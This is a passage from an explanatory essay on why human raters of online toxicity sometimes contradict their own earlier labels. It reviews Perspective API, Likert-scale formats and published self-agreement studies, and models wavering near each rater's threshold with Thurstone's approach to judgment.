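# Why the same rater judges a borderline toxic comment differently, and what Likert scales leave out

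## What does it mean for a rater to disagree with themselves?

In toxicity labelling, people called raters (or annotators, in many papers) read online comments and mark the ones that are rude or hostile enough to spoil a discussion. Engineers use the labels to train and test classifiers, programs that score new comments automatically. The best known is Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems, and *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak.

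Researchers and developers have used Perspective's scores well beyond comment sections. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Social scientists used it in 50 of them to measure how people talk online, developers used it in 29 to filter toxic text out of training data for language models, and researchers used it in 61 to evaluate language models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day. The way of asking about toxicity that developed around it remains in use, sometimes with language models as the raters. The prompts in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), for example, give them a close variant of Jigsaw's question.

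Raters are often crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, paid 17,280 people in the United States a dollar each to rate 20 comments and answer questions about themselves. The median participant finished in 13 minutes, which leaves less than 40 seconds per comment. Some projects select raters more carefully. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), an outside company tested candidates on 50 screening questions, explained any they got wrong, and dropped anyone who scored below 75%.

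Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and that will probably drive people out of a discussion. Read strictly, this definition requires both conditions. The instructions given to raters are looser. In the template that Goyal and colleagues reprint, a comment counts as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make someone leave, so either condition is enough. Hartmann and colleagues criticise this mismatch because it means that classifiers learn from labels that don't match the published definition. The mismatch matters most for mild comments, because a remark that is a little rude but would drive nobody away is toxic only under the instructions.

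### The answers on offer

A real comment makes the formats easier to compare. Kumar and colleagues give an example of text that Perspective scores at about 0.5 on its scale from 0 to 1. The writer begins "I'm so sick of this mess", argues that neither main American party becomes good just because the other is bad, and ends with the hashtag #BothPartiesSuck. The comment is weary and a bit coarse, and it insults two large organisations but no particular person.

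The simplest format is yes or no. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) uses it in one of its prompts, where the answer should be "yes" if the text is toxic and "no" otherwise. The prompt was written for language models but is typical of such instructions. A rater who finds the both-parties comment slightly toxic has to round that impression up to "yes" or down to "no".

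Jigsaw's own format has four steps. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, used it to label 1.8 million comments from news sites, a collection known as Civil Comments that many later studies reuse. The version in Goyal and colleagues spells out each step:

| Answer | Code | Meaning given to raters |
|---|---|---|
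| Very toxic | −2 | Very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful, or very likely to make someone leave or stop sharing their view |
| Toxic | −1 | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, or somewhat likely to have that effect |
| I'm not sure | 0 | Could be toxic depending on the context, but the rater is unsure |
| Not toxic | 1 | Neutral, civil or even nice, and very unlikely to discourage the conversation |

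The both-parties comment fits none of these options well. It is hardly "neutral, civil, or even nice", but calling it toxic gives it the same rating as plainly ruder remarks. The description of "I'm not sure" concerns doubt about context, so it isn't a middle option for a rater who is sure that the comment is slightly toxic.

Papers in this field call such a set of ordered answers a Likert scale. Strictly, the name applies only to scales that run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but few papers here follow that rule. Kumar and colleagues used a longer one, with five steps from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and in aggregate their participants rated 39% of comments slightly or moderately toxic. Other five-step scales label only the two ends, so the rater has to decide what a 2 or a 3 means. Seven-step scales divide the same range more finely.

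Researchers usually reduce the answers to two categories afterwards, whatever scale they use. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) describes the usual treatment of the four-step scale: "toxic" and "very toxic" become 1, while "not toxic" and "unsure" become 0. Goyal and colleagues then train their classifiers on the share of raters who chose either toxic answer. Longer scales are reduced too. When Kumar and colleagues computed an average toxicity score in a pilot survey, they counted only "moderately toxic" and above, so "slightly toxic" was treated the same as "not at all toxic".

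### Between raters and within one rater

Suppose five people read the both-parties comment and two of them answer "toxic", giving it a score of 0.4. At least two quite different situations could produce that score.

In the first case, two of the raters would call the comment toxic every time they saw it, and the other three never would. In the second, each of the five has a 40% chance of answering "toxic" on any viewing, and two out of five is the most likely result. Showing everyone the comment again would distinguish the two cases. Every rater in the first case would repeat their earlier answer, while a rater in the second would do so only 52% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 for two answers of "toxic", plus 0.6 × 0.6 for two of "not toxic").

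A little algebra shows what a single round of labels can and cannot reveal. Write $p_r$ for the chance that rater $r$ answers "toxic" on one viewing, and $\bar{p}$ for the average of that chance across all raters. The variance of one label from a randomly chosen rater splits into two parts:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \mathrm{Var}(p_r) + \mathrm{mean}\left[p_r(1-p_r)\right]$$

The first term on the right is disagreement between raters, and the second is disagreement within them. Suppose $\bar{p}$ is 0.4 in a large population of raters, so the left side is 0.24. The right side is then 0.24 + 0 if the raters are settled and 0 + 0.24 if they are unsettled. With one label per rater, we can estimate only the left side. A thousand more raters would make that estimate more precise, but we still wouldn't know the split for this comment. To separate the two terms, we need a second label from the same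 person.

Researchers almost never collect a second label from the same rater. To decide how many ratings to buy for each comment, Kumar and colleagues ran a pilot with ten people per comment and measured how quickly the average settled. After two ratings, 37% of comments were within 10% of their final average, and after five ratings 78% were, so they chose five. This is a sensible way to estimate an average over people, but it assumes that each person would give the same comment the same rating every time.

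Research on disagreement has also mostly looked at differences between raters. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) describes a shift towards recruiting more raters per item and publishing each person's labels instead of a majority verdict, with harmful language the area with the most such data. The new datasets include a lot of information about the raters, so researchers can test whether, say, younger raters or those who have suffered harassment see more toxicity. But adding raters doesn't show whether any one of them would give the same answer next week.

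*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reliability of labels, measured by agreement between raters, from their stability, measured by each rater's agreement with their own earlier answers (self-agreement, or "intra-annotator agreement" in the technical literature). The researchers searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found that 56 out of more than 80,000 reported self-agreement, less than 0.07%. They acknowledge that many of the rest had no reason to report it. But when a paper uses data from raters, omitting self-agreement amounts to assuming it is perfect, and the researchers' own raters contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time.

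They also propose reading the two measures together. If raters disagree with one another but stick to their own answers, the likely cause is a real difference of perspective. If they disagree with one another and with themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling was poor. In the first test of this idea, two postdoctoral researchers sorted the items as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous, but their categories were not significantly related to the measured agreement. The two also had great trouble agreeing with each other, so the result may be partly due to their sorting. The distinction between the two kinds of disagreement still holds, but it is uncertain how much the pattern of agreement reveals about why raters disagree.

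The distinction also affects what "borderline" can mean. For self-agreement, a borderline comment is one that a given rater sees as close to their own line between toxic and not toxic. In another pilot, Kumar and colleagues found that agreement between raters was 90% for comments with Perspective scores below 0.1, about 65% for those between 0.5 and 0.6, and 80% for those above 0.9. The lower agreement in the middle doesn't show that individual raters found those comments borderline. A joke about religion, for example, might divide raters even if each of them finds it easy to judge.

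### The claim about slight toxicity

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) surveys the literature and classifies the reasons raters disagree about toxicity. One reason is that raters can disagree with themselves. According to the paper, a rater who is shown the same borderline-toxic comment repeatedly may not give the same answer each time. The probability that a given rater calls a given comment toxic, p(toxic | comment, rater), therefore "isn't guaranteed to be binary".

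The expression is the probability of the answer "toxic" given this comment and this rater, the same quantity as $p_r$ above. The vertical bar means "given". If people had fixed opinions and reported them without error, the probability would always be 0 or 1. A value of 0.3 means that if the rater judged the comment ten times, with no memory of the earlier times, about three of the answers would be "toxic".

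Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this variation to the use of Likert scales, which turn judgments of degree into fixed answers. Because "we don't have a way to signal a slightly toxic comment", they argue, such comments go unnoticed.

The claim that raters disagree with themselves is separate from the claim that the answer scale is partly to blame. Showing people the same comments twice tests the first, but testing the second requires a comparison between scales. A rater might judge mild comments inconsistently on any scale, because their impression of the comment or their standard for toxicity changes from day to day. A scale might also hide slight toxicity without making raters inconsistent. If a rater answers "not toxic" to every slightly toxic comment, their answers are consistent, but the data don't record the slight toxicity. Fixing one problem therefore may not fix the other.

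The second claim is also too broad as worded. It holds for yes-or-no questions and Jigsaw's four-step scale, but the five-step scale that Kumar and colleagues had used two years earlier includes "slightly toxic". The complaint applies to particular scales, and whether a better one would make raters more consistent is an empirical question.

Zhang and colleagues do not try to settle the question. Their entry is three sentences long, with no data or citations, and says they know of no existing work that focuses on this type of disagreement. But elsewhere in the survey they cite an early version of *Consistency is Key* for measuring how stable labels are over time, so they presumably meant only that nobody had linked the instability to borderline comments or to the scale.

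Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy has four main branches: differences among raters, problems with the comments, unclear instructions, and randomness. Variation within a single rater belongs to the randomness branch, which has separate entries for stochastic errors, such as misclicks and lapses of attention, and for a lack of quality control by whoever commissioned the labels. A rater who sees a comment again after a long enough interval may also answer differently because their understanding has changed. Zhang and colleagues classify that under differences among raters, since the new answer is as sincere as the old one.

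The randomness category fits the first half of the claim better than the second. If raters waver because the form has no option that matches what they think, the cause is the design of the task. The taxonomy already lists this under unclear instructions as "template ambiguity", which covers comments for which the form does not define a correct choice. A slightly toxic comment on a four-step scale seems to be a clear case.

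In principle, the three ways raters contradict themselves should produce different patterns. Misclicks can happen on any comment, however plainly toxic or harmless. A change of belief should cause a lasting shift in one direction in a rater's answers on similar comments. Wavering should occur mostly on comments near the rater's own threshold for toxicity, with answers changing in both directions. Showing a rater one comment twice isn't enough to distinguish these causes. A rater who answered "toxic" in March and "not toxic" in April may have misclicked, changed their mind, or found the comment borderline both times.

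## How often do raters change their own labels?

In the few studies where people labelled the same texts twice for toxicity, offensive language or hate speech, they repeated their earlier answer between 74% and 98% of the time on average. The lowest figures come from crowd workers who judged contentious texts twice, at least two weeks apart. The highest comes from one person relabelling a sample of mostly clear cases. Self-agreement depends on the mix of items and the time between viewings.

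### Measuring self-agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of items that a rater labels the same way both times. It can overstate a rater's consistency when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a rater labels 100 comments in March and again in April, and calls ten of them toxic each time, but only five comments are in both sets of ten. Ten labels have changed, five in each direction, so self-agreement is 90%. Yet the rater repeated only half of the "toxic" labels, and 85 of the 90 matches are comments the rater never called toxic.

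Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ that would arise if the rater handed out the same proportions of labels at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

In the example, random answers would match 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 for "toxic" twice, plus 0.9 × 0.9 for "not toxic" twice). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If the rater had called half of the comments toxic each time, again with ten changes, random answers would match 50% of the time and kappa would be 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which some studies report instead, also corrects for chance agreement. It can also count a one-step change on an ordered scale as a smaller disagreement than a three-step change.

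Neither measure corrects for raters remembering their earlier labels. For example, a rater might repeat 75% of their labels when judging afresh. If they see the same comments an hour later, remember 40% of their labels and give those again, their measured self-agreement is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 85%. The extra ten points come from memory.

Many published figures probably have this problem. Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers that report self-agreement and checked how long raters waited before seeing the same item again. Fifteen papers gave too little information to work out the gap, and in most of the others raters saw the repeats in the same session. Two of the papers tested the effect of the gap directly. In one, raters matched the words of a sentence to the words of its translation, and their consistency fell steadily as the gap grew from one week to two weeks to a month. The other,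 by Kiritchenko and Mohammad, found a similar decline over gaps of minutes to days. But a longer gap isn't necessarily better, because it also gives raters time to change their minds for good reasons.

### Texts chosen because raters had disagreed

Abercrombie and colleagues left two weeks between the two rounds of their own experiment. From each of four existing English datasets, they took 50 texts that the original raters had disagreed about. For one dataset, raters judged whether each text was offensive. The other three tasks concerned sentiment, entailment (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) and anaphora (whether a word such as "it" refers to anything). The researchers recruited crowd workers in the United States who spoke English as their first language and had a perfect approval record on the platform. Thirty people began the first task, and 16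 finished both rounds of all four tasks.

On the offensive-language texts, these 16 raters gave the same label both times 74.4% of the time. Two different raters agreed 68.3% of the time, only about six points less often. Kappa was low for both, at 0.27 for self-agreement and 0.05 between raters. Self-agreement was 69.2% for sentiment, 72.6% for entailment and 80.5% for anaphora, with an overall average of 74.2%. The researchers had predicted that raters would be more consistent on the two social tasks, offence and sentiment, than on the two linguistic ones. Instead, self-agreement was higher for offence and anaphora than for sentiment and entailment.

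Every rater changed many of their labels, so a few careless people can't explain the low average. Over all 200 items, the least consistent rater repeated 67.5% of their labels and the most consistent repeated 81.5%. The standard deviation across raters was 4.3 percentage points, and chance alone would produce about three points even if all 16 were equally consistent.

The researchers set out their proposal for reading self-agreement and between-rater agreement together as a matrix with four cells:

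| Agreement with oneself | Agreement between raters | Proposed reading | Share of offensive-language items |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Straightforward item, good labels | 38% |
| High | Low | Subjective item on which people hold different, settled views | 18% |
| Low | Low | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor labelling | 30% |
| Low | High | Systematic errors, or a shift in values | 14% |

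The first test of the matrix did not give a statistically significant result (p = 0.26), perhaps partly because the two experts who sorted the items agreed poorly. Their kappa was 0.26 for the offensive-language items and 0.02 for the anaphora items.

The small number of raters is another likely reason for the failure. With 16 raters, each item's self-agreement figure has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The figures for the offensive-language items had a standard deviation of 15 points, so roughly half of their variance could be due to chance. Many items would probably move to a different cell if another 16 people labelled them.

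The fourth cell is also hard to fill for a mathematical reason. If each rater has a fixed chance of calling a text offensive, raters can't, on average, agree with each other more often than with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues expected few items there, but seven of the 50 offensive-language texts landed in it. Chance or the cutoff between "high" and "low" agreement may account for some of them. The matrix is therefore more useful for describing a whole dataset, where such errors average out, than for diagnosing one comment.

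### Hate speech in two languages

*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) had already found almost the same self-agreement on texts that were not picked for disagreement. The study recruited 30 native German speakers fluent in English, who judged 96 texts, half in each language, as hateful or not hateful. The definition covered language that threatens or demeans people because of a facet of their identity, such as gender or ethnicity. Between two and eight weeks later, they judged the same texts again, half of them now in the other language. The analysis covers the 22 people who finished both rounds and passed every attention check.

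Raters repeated their own labels 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49, and agreed with each other 64.2% of the time. They repeated 76.9% of their labels when the language changed and 72.3% when it stayed the same. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people tend to feel swearwords less strongly in a second language and may judge moral questions differently in it. The result is also mild evidence that two weeks is long enough for memory to fade, since raters who recalled the exact wording should have been more consistent when the language stayed the same. Raters who came back later were not noticeably less consistent than those who came back after two weeks, although few people waited that long.

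Individual raters repeated between 20% and 91.6% of their labels, a far wider range than in the 2025 experiment. Someone flipping a coin would repeat about half, so 20% is too low for ordinary wavering. The rater at 20% must have reversed most of their labels, perhaps by adopting a much stricter or looser standard in the second round. Without that rater, the average rises to about 77%.

The majority label of the 22 raters was more stable than individual raters' labels because individual changes partly cancelled out. It stayed the same on 88.4% of texts. Raters changed their own labels more often on texts that divided the group (a correlation of 0.62). The researchers tested whether features such as length, offensive words, political terms and the original label predicted self-agreement. None did to any useful degree, perhaps because 96 texts are too few.

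### Higher figures from trained raters

Raters with more training changed fewer labels. In *Retweet communities reveal the main sources of hate speech*, Evkoski, Pelicon and colleagues (2022) gave ten experienced raters guidelines and a trial round, then had them label 60,000 Slovenian tweets. The tweets were sampled from three years of traffic, not chosen because they were disputed. Nine in ten were labelled by two different people, and the rest were labelled twice by the same person. Raters gave the same label both times on 88% of the 5,981 tweets they labelled twice (alpha 0.79), while two different raters agreed 79% of the time (alpha 0.60).

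Self-agreement was higher still in *ConvAbuse* (2021), a dataset of abusive messages that people sent to chatbots. Its expert raters worked under closer supervision and reached a kappa of 0.89. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran cite it as the only earlier result they knew of for a comparable task. Their own kappa was 0.49. Training, supervision, the texts or the time between viewings could explain the difference, but the studies differ in too many ways to say which.

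Arhin, Baldini and three colleagues tested their own consistency by labelling the same 100 posts twice, at least a week apart. The posts came from a dataset of socially biased language. Their paper, *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), defines consistency as giving similar texts the same label, and it also cites contradictory labels on similar posts in published datasets. Those contradictions are weak evidence of self-disagreement, because two similar posts may still differ in a way that matters.

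Two of the five raters gave each post one label (offensive, normal or undecided) and repeated an average of 91% of their labels. The other three gave each post three labels. For the strict label, any text with an offensive word counted as offensive. For the relaxed label, raters could draw on their own values, and for the third, they supposed that the writer belonged to the group in question. They repeated an average of 86% of their strict labels and 89% of each of the other two kinds. The strict labels were the least consistent, even though the strict rule sounds the easiest to apply mechanically. One of the three raters repeated 99% of their strict labels, so the other two must have averaged about 80%. With so few raters, differences between people could easily hide any effect of the labeling form. Arhin and colleagues present the results as ideas to test further.

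*ToxiFrench* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest self-agreement. Its main rater relabelled 500 comments from French forums, half of which they had first marked as toxic, and gave the same label 97–98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.96. A second rater agreed with the first on about 90% of the sample. Delaval and colleagues take these results to suggest a ceiling of around 90% for any classifier on their data.

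### Which labels change

The French study also includes rare data on the comments where a rater wavered. In the second round, the rater could answer "yes", "maybe yes", "maybe no" or "no". The published percentages imply that the rater changed sides on 11 of the 500 comments. Ten of those changes were among the 43 comments the rater answered with a "maybe", and one was among the 457 that got a firm "yes" or "no".

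This is the pattern to expect if raters waver on comments close to their own threshold. But it comes from only one rater, who expressed the doubt at the same moment as the new answer. A better test would ask for doubts in the first round and check whether they predict changes in the second. Still, the result shows how the overall score can be high even when the labels on a small set of borderline comments are very unstable. When Delaval and colleagues merge "maybe yes" with "yes" and "maybe no" with "no", the 97–98% figure doesn't show that set separately.

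The Slovenian data show a similar pattern by category. The scale had four ordered classes: acceptable, inappropriate, offensive and violent. "Inappropriate", the mildest of the three unacceptable classes, covered obscene or vulgar tweets that weren't aimed at any person or group. When raters chose it on one viewing, they chose it on the other only 62% of the time, compared with 92% for "acceptable", 85% for "offensive" and 69% for "violent". Agreement on "inappropriate" was low partly because the label was rare, and a rare label has fewer chances to match. The class also describes a type of language more than a degree of toxicity, so it isn't quite a "slightly toxic" option.

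Raters changed the class of 12% of tweets in this study. The agreement scores for acceptable and unacceptable tweets imply that about 10% of tweets moved between those two categories, so most changes were about whether a tweet was acceptable rather than how offensive it was. The extra classes therefore added only a little disagreement to what a two-way choice would have produced.

Repeated ratings in related tasks also suggest that raters waver near boundaries. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), raters who saw an English tweet twice gave it the same sentiment 78% of the time, but they switched between positive and negative on only about 3% of tweets. The remaining changes were into or out of the neutral class. Self-agreement was lower for Albanian tweets, at 58%. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two Estonian raters used a continuous scale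 of subjectivity and moved their scores most on texts they had at first disagreed about.

Raters may change their labels because they have learned from the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people identify techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again. Raters agreed with their own earlier labels at an alpha of only 0.44, compared with 0.32 between raters. But when language models were given 30 examples to learn from, they predicted labels on the other dialogues better with the second set of labels than with the first (0.54 against 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match). Raters also tended to replace broad categories with more specific ones. Some of the inconsistency was probably improvement, although the models'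 gain was small.

### How much disagreement comes from within raters?

Repeat labels make it possible to estimate the split that a single round cannot show, between differences among people and variation within each person. Suppose that a rater's chance of giving each answer is the same on both viewings, and that the first answer doesn't influence the second. Then the within-rater share of the variation in labels is the rate at which raters contradict themselves divided by the rate at which they contradict one another. For the offensive-language texts this is 25.6% divided by 31.7%, or about 81%. The same calculation for the other studies gives:

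| Study | Texts | Changed own label | Differed from another rater | Within-rater share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Consistency is Key* | Offensive language, chosen for disagreement | 25.6% | 31.7% | 81% |
| Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran | Hate speech in English and German | 25.5% | 35.8% | 71% |
| *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* | Sentiment of English tweets | 21.8% | 32.5% | 67% |
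| Evkoski and colleagues | Slovenian tweets, four classes | 12% | 21% | 57% |
| Delaval and colleagues | French forum comments, one rater repeating | 2.2% | 10% | 22% |

In four of the five, more than half of the apparent disagreement between raters would come from individual raters varying in their own answers. These estimates are rough, because the within-rater share includes misclicks and lasting changes of mind as well as wavering, and the French row depends on one careful person. Raters who remember their earlier answers would also look more consistent than they are, which would bias the shares downwards. Even so, the estimates are a reason not to assume that every split vote reflects a difference in perspective.

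These shares don't show how often labels change in ordinary moderation. The finding that raters contradict themselves about a quarter of the time comes from texts that Abercrombie and colleagues chose because earlier raters had disagreed about them. The bilingual texts weren't chosen that way, but the original raters had called 41% of them hateful, and many dealt with bitter subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. By contrast, Arhin and colleagues report that only 7% of the 1.8 million comments in Jigsaw's collection were considered toxic by at least half of the raters. When most comments are plainly harmless, as in that collection, raters should change far fewer than a quarter of their labels. The Slovenian figure of 12% is probably a better guide to what trained raters do on a broad sample, though political tweets aren't typical of all online comments.

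### Was the problem really unstudied in 2023?

Several of these results were already in print when Zhang and colleagues wrote in November 2023 that they knew of no work focusing on this kind of variation. The claim would have been more accurate in 2021. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, published that year, reports no known earlier hate-speech labelling that checked raters against themselves. It argues for such checks on the grounds that people may reasonably disagree with one another about a subjective question, but each of them can still be expected to give the same answer twice.

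The remark was out of date as a general statement about raters contradicting themselves. *ConvAbuse* and *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* appeared in 2021, and the Slovenian study in March 2022. The bilingual experiment came out in July 2023, four months before the survey, and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran is an author of both papers.

Researchers paid little attention to how often raters change their own labels. More than half of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found were about machine translation, and only one, *ConvAbuse*, was about abusive language. Researchers who explained why they collected repeat labels usually wanted to check the quality of the labels or the consistency of the raters. None of the 56 papers discussed the possibility that a rater's inconsistency might be informative about the text.

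The remark also holds up against the studies described here if it is read narrowly, as being about borderline comments and the answer scale. Evkoski and colleagues came closest to addressing this by reporting separate figures for each class, but their main subject was how hate speech spreads on Twitter. Arhin and colleagues compared two forms that differed in the number of questions, not in the number of steps between "normal" and "offensive". None of the toxicity and hate-speech studies before November 2023 asked raters how close a comment was to their own threshold, or tested whether they changed fewer answers on a finer scale.

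## Why would one person judge the same comment differently twice?

A comment can seem slightly more toxic to the same rater on one reading than on the next. This can change the label if the comment is close to the rater's threshold, the point above which they answer "toxic", but not if it is plainly vicious or plainly harmless. This is the simplest explanation of why raters contradict themselves. Psychologists have used the same idea for about a century to describe judgments of weights, handwriting and crimes, and we can use it to calculate numbers to compare with the relabelling studies.

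### A noisy impression and a threshold

Gustav Fechner proposed in 1860 that the sensation of a weight in the hand varies at random from one lift to the next. Thurstone's *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927) extended the idea to qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. Someone who looks at the same specimen many times forms one impression most often, and the others spread around it. In a companion paper, *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone called the standard deviation of that spread the "discriminal dispersion".

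The approach suits toxicity because it doesn't require a correct answer. Thurstone points out in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the calculation uses the proportion of judgments that are alike, not the proportion that are right. *The Measurement of Value* describes how Thurstone applied the approach to a moral question, how serious different offences are relative to each other.

Thurstone's law concerns comparisons between two items. To describe a yes-or-no label, we can replace one item with a threshold, an idea from signal detection theory. An introductory text, *theory of signal detection*, describes the threshold as a decision point that people adjust to the circumstances, not a fixed limit on what they can perceive.

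Let $m$ be the toxicity that a particular rater typically perceives in a comment. On each viewing, the perceived toxicity is $m$ plus a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $s$. The rater answers "toxic" if the total is above their threshold $t$. If the random amounts follow a normal distribution, the probability of that answer is

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{m - t}{s}\right)$$

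Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution below the point $z$ standard deviations above its average, so $\Phi(0)$ is 50% and $\Phi(1)$ is about 84%. This $p$ is the p(toxic | comment, rater) in the claim by Zhang and colleagues, and the formula gives a reason it can fall between 0 and 1.

Now suppose the rater sees the comment twice and the first answer has no influence on the second. The label can change from "toxic" to "not toxic", with probability $p(1-p)$, or the other way, with the same probability. The total chance of a change is therefore $2p(1-p)$:

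| Distance of the comment from the threshold | Chance of the rater's less common answer | Chance that two labels differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 31% | 43% |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 27% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The raters in *Consistency is Key* repeated 74% of their labels on offensive-language texts. The model gives this rate if every text is about one standard deviation from each reader's threshold. But real texts vary in difficulty, and quite different mixtures produce almost the same average. If half the texts were exactly at the threshold and half were far from it, raters would repeat 75% of their labels.

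A smooth spread is more realistic. Suppose the texts' typical toxicity follows a normal distribution centred on the threshold, with a standard deviation 1.5 times that of the noise. Raters would again repeat 74% of their labels. About half of the texts would lie within one standard deviation of the noise from the threshold, and those texts would produce about 80% of the label changes. If the same raters labelled texts spread over a range three times as wide, they would repeat 90% of their labels, although their judgment would be no steadier. This is one reason not to compare self-agreement between studies without looking at the texts.

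Repeated labels also can't distinguish a borderline comment from an ambiguous one. Thurstone expected some items to have a larger spread than others, such as handwriting that is beautiful but unusual, or a specimen in a foreign language. A sarcastic comment might also have a large spread, so the rater could often find it harmless even though its typical toxicity is well above the threshold. If we double both the distance from the threshold and the standard deviation, the chance of a changed label remains 27%. Some ambiguous comments may not fit a normal curve, because the rater takes them either as a joke or as an insult and rarely as something in between. Thurstone found that the distribution was close to normal in most experiments, but not for certain items.

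### Olives, bookends and other borderline cases

The best-known test of this pattern was about everyday categories, not toxicity. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students whether each of 540 things belonged to a category such as furniture, and later asked them the same questions again. The students were consistent about chairs, which are clearly furniture, and cucumbers, which clearly aren't, but they often changed their answers about things in between, such as bookends.

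Overall, 12% of the answers changed, according to Verheyen, White and Égré, in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (2019). Gregory Murphy's textbook *The Big Book of Concepts* breaks the figure down in a passage quoted in the essay *Concepts Don't Work That Way*. Students changed 22% of their answers on intermediate items, such as whether an olive is a fruit, but under 3% on the best examples and the clear non-members. In the threshold model, a 22% rate of change corresponds to items a little more than one standard deviation from the threshold, and 3% to items a little more than two away. (Murphy gives the time between sessions as two weeks. Verheyen and colleagues say it was a month.)

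Later experiments in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories* (Hampton, Dubois and Yeh, 2006) found much the same. Students repeated the task after three to four weeks, with instructions to judge afresh without trying to recall their earlier answers. They changed about 10% of their answers overall and about 18% on items in the middle of the range.

Verheyen and colleagues had 60 students judge mostly borderline items twice. The students changed 16% of their answers about ordinary categories, such as fish and tools, and 19% about categories invented for a purpose, such as things to rescue from a burning house. Only eight of the 132 items received the same answer twice from every student, and all eight were clear members of their categories, such as goldfish, tennis and hammers. This is a demanding standard, because even if each student had only a 3% chance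 of changing their answer about an item, all 60 would repeat their answers only about one time in six.

The model also predicts the shape of the curve that links a property such as toxicity to the chance of a "yes". Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, tested this on 482 of McCloskey and Glucksberg's items. A separate group of students had rated how typical each item was of its category, and these ratings stood in for $m$. After one correction for differences between the category lists, a normal threshold curve accounted for 86% of the variation in how often people said "yes". Hampton's data combine answers from many people, so the curve partly reflects differences in their thresholds. But McCloskey and Glucksberg had found that individuals changed their answers on the same items that divided the group.

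Thirty-six items, or 7.5%, lay well off the curve. People were less willing to call a whale a fish than its typicality rating suggested, and more willing to call a tomato a fruit. They seem to have used knowledge that a single typicality scale leaves out. Online comments probably include similar exceptions. If someone quotes an insult to object to it, the comment resembles toxic ones, but a rater who notices the quotation may confidently answer "not toxic".

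### Could it just be carelessness?

Misclicks and lapses of attention also affect obvious comments, so we can use those comments to estimate how common they are. Suppose a rater stops paying attention on 3% of viewings and picks one of two labels at random. About 3% of their labels would then change between two viewings of comments they would otherwise always judge the same way. Lapses at this rate could explain all the changes on clear items in McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, but at most about 3 of the 22 percentage points on intermediate items. Murphy also concludes that people were uncertain about the borderline items, not generally inattentive.

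The same calculation works for toxicity with the French forum data. If the main rater in *ToxiFrench* had changed "maybe" answers as rarely as firm ones, there would have been about 0.1 changes among the 43 "maybe" comments instead of ten. Random misclicks therefore explain that rater's changes very poorly.

Haste is harder to rule out than misclicks. A hurried rater can still label a death threat or a thank-you note correctly, so they will mostly mislabel comments that need some thought. Zhang and colleagues describe raters who look for swearwords to save time, and quick readers who miss the one toxic sentence in a long comment. In one of their examples, a classifier wrongly flagged "Oh, I feel like such an asshole now. Sorry, bud." as toxic. A rater who skims might make the same mistake one day and read the apology properly the next.

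In the threshold model, haste increases the noise $s$. Careful and hurried raters would both change their labels on comments near the threshold, so such changes are no evidence against haste. To test for haste, researchers could give some raters more time or better pay and see whether their self-agreement rises. The model also implies a limit to how much this could help. If extra care halves the noise, a comment that was one standard deviation from the threshold is now two away, and its chance of a changed label falls from 27% to 4.4%. But a comment exactly at the threshold still has a 50% chance, however careful the rater is.

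Hampton and colleagues found some indirect evidence that engagement isn't the main problem. In a second experiment, they asked people to explain each task aloud and then spend a minute describing how they would approach it. Disagreement between people stayed at 17% in one version of the task and rose from 18% to 21% in the other. However, each person did the task only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether thinking aloud would have made each person's own judgments more consistent.

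### Causes that leave different patterns

Several other things could change a rater's answer between two viewings. They are easier to tell apart over many comments than on one:

| Cause | Labels most likely to change | Direction of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary noise | Comments near the rater's threshold | Both ways, about equally |
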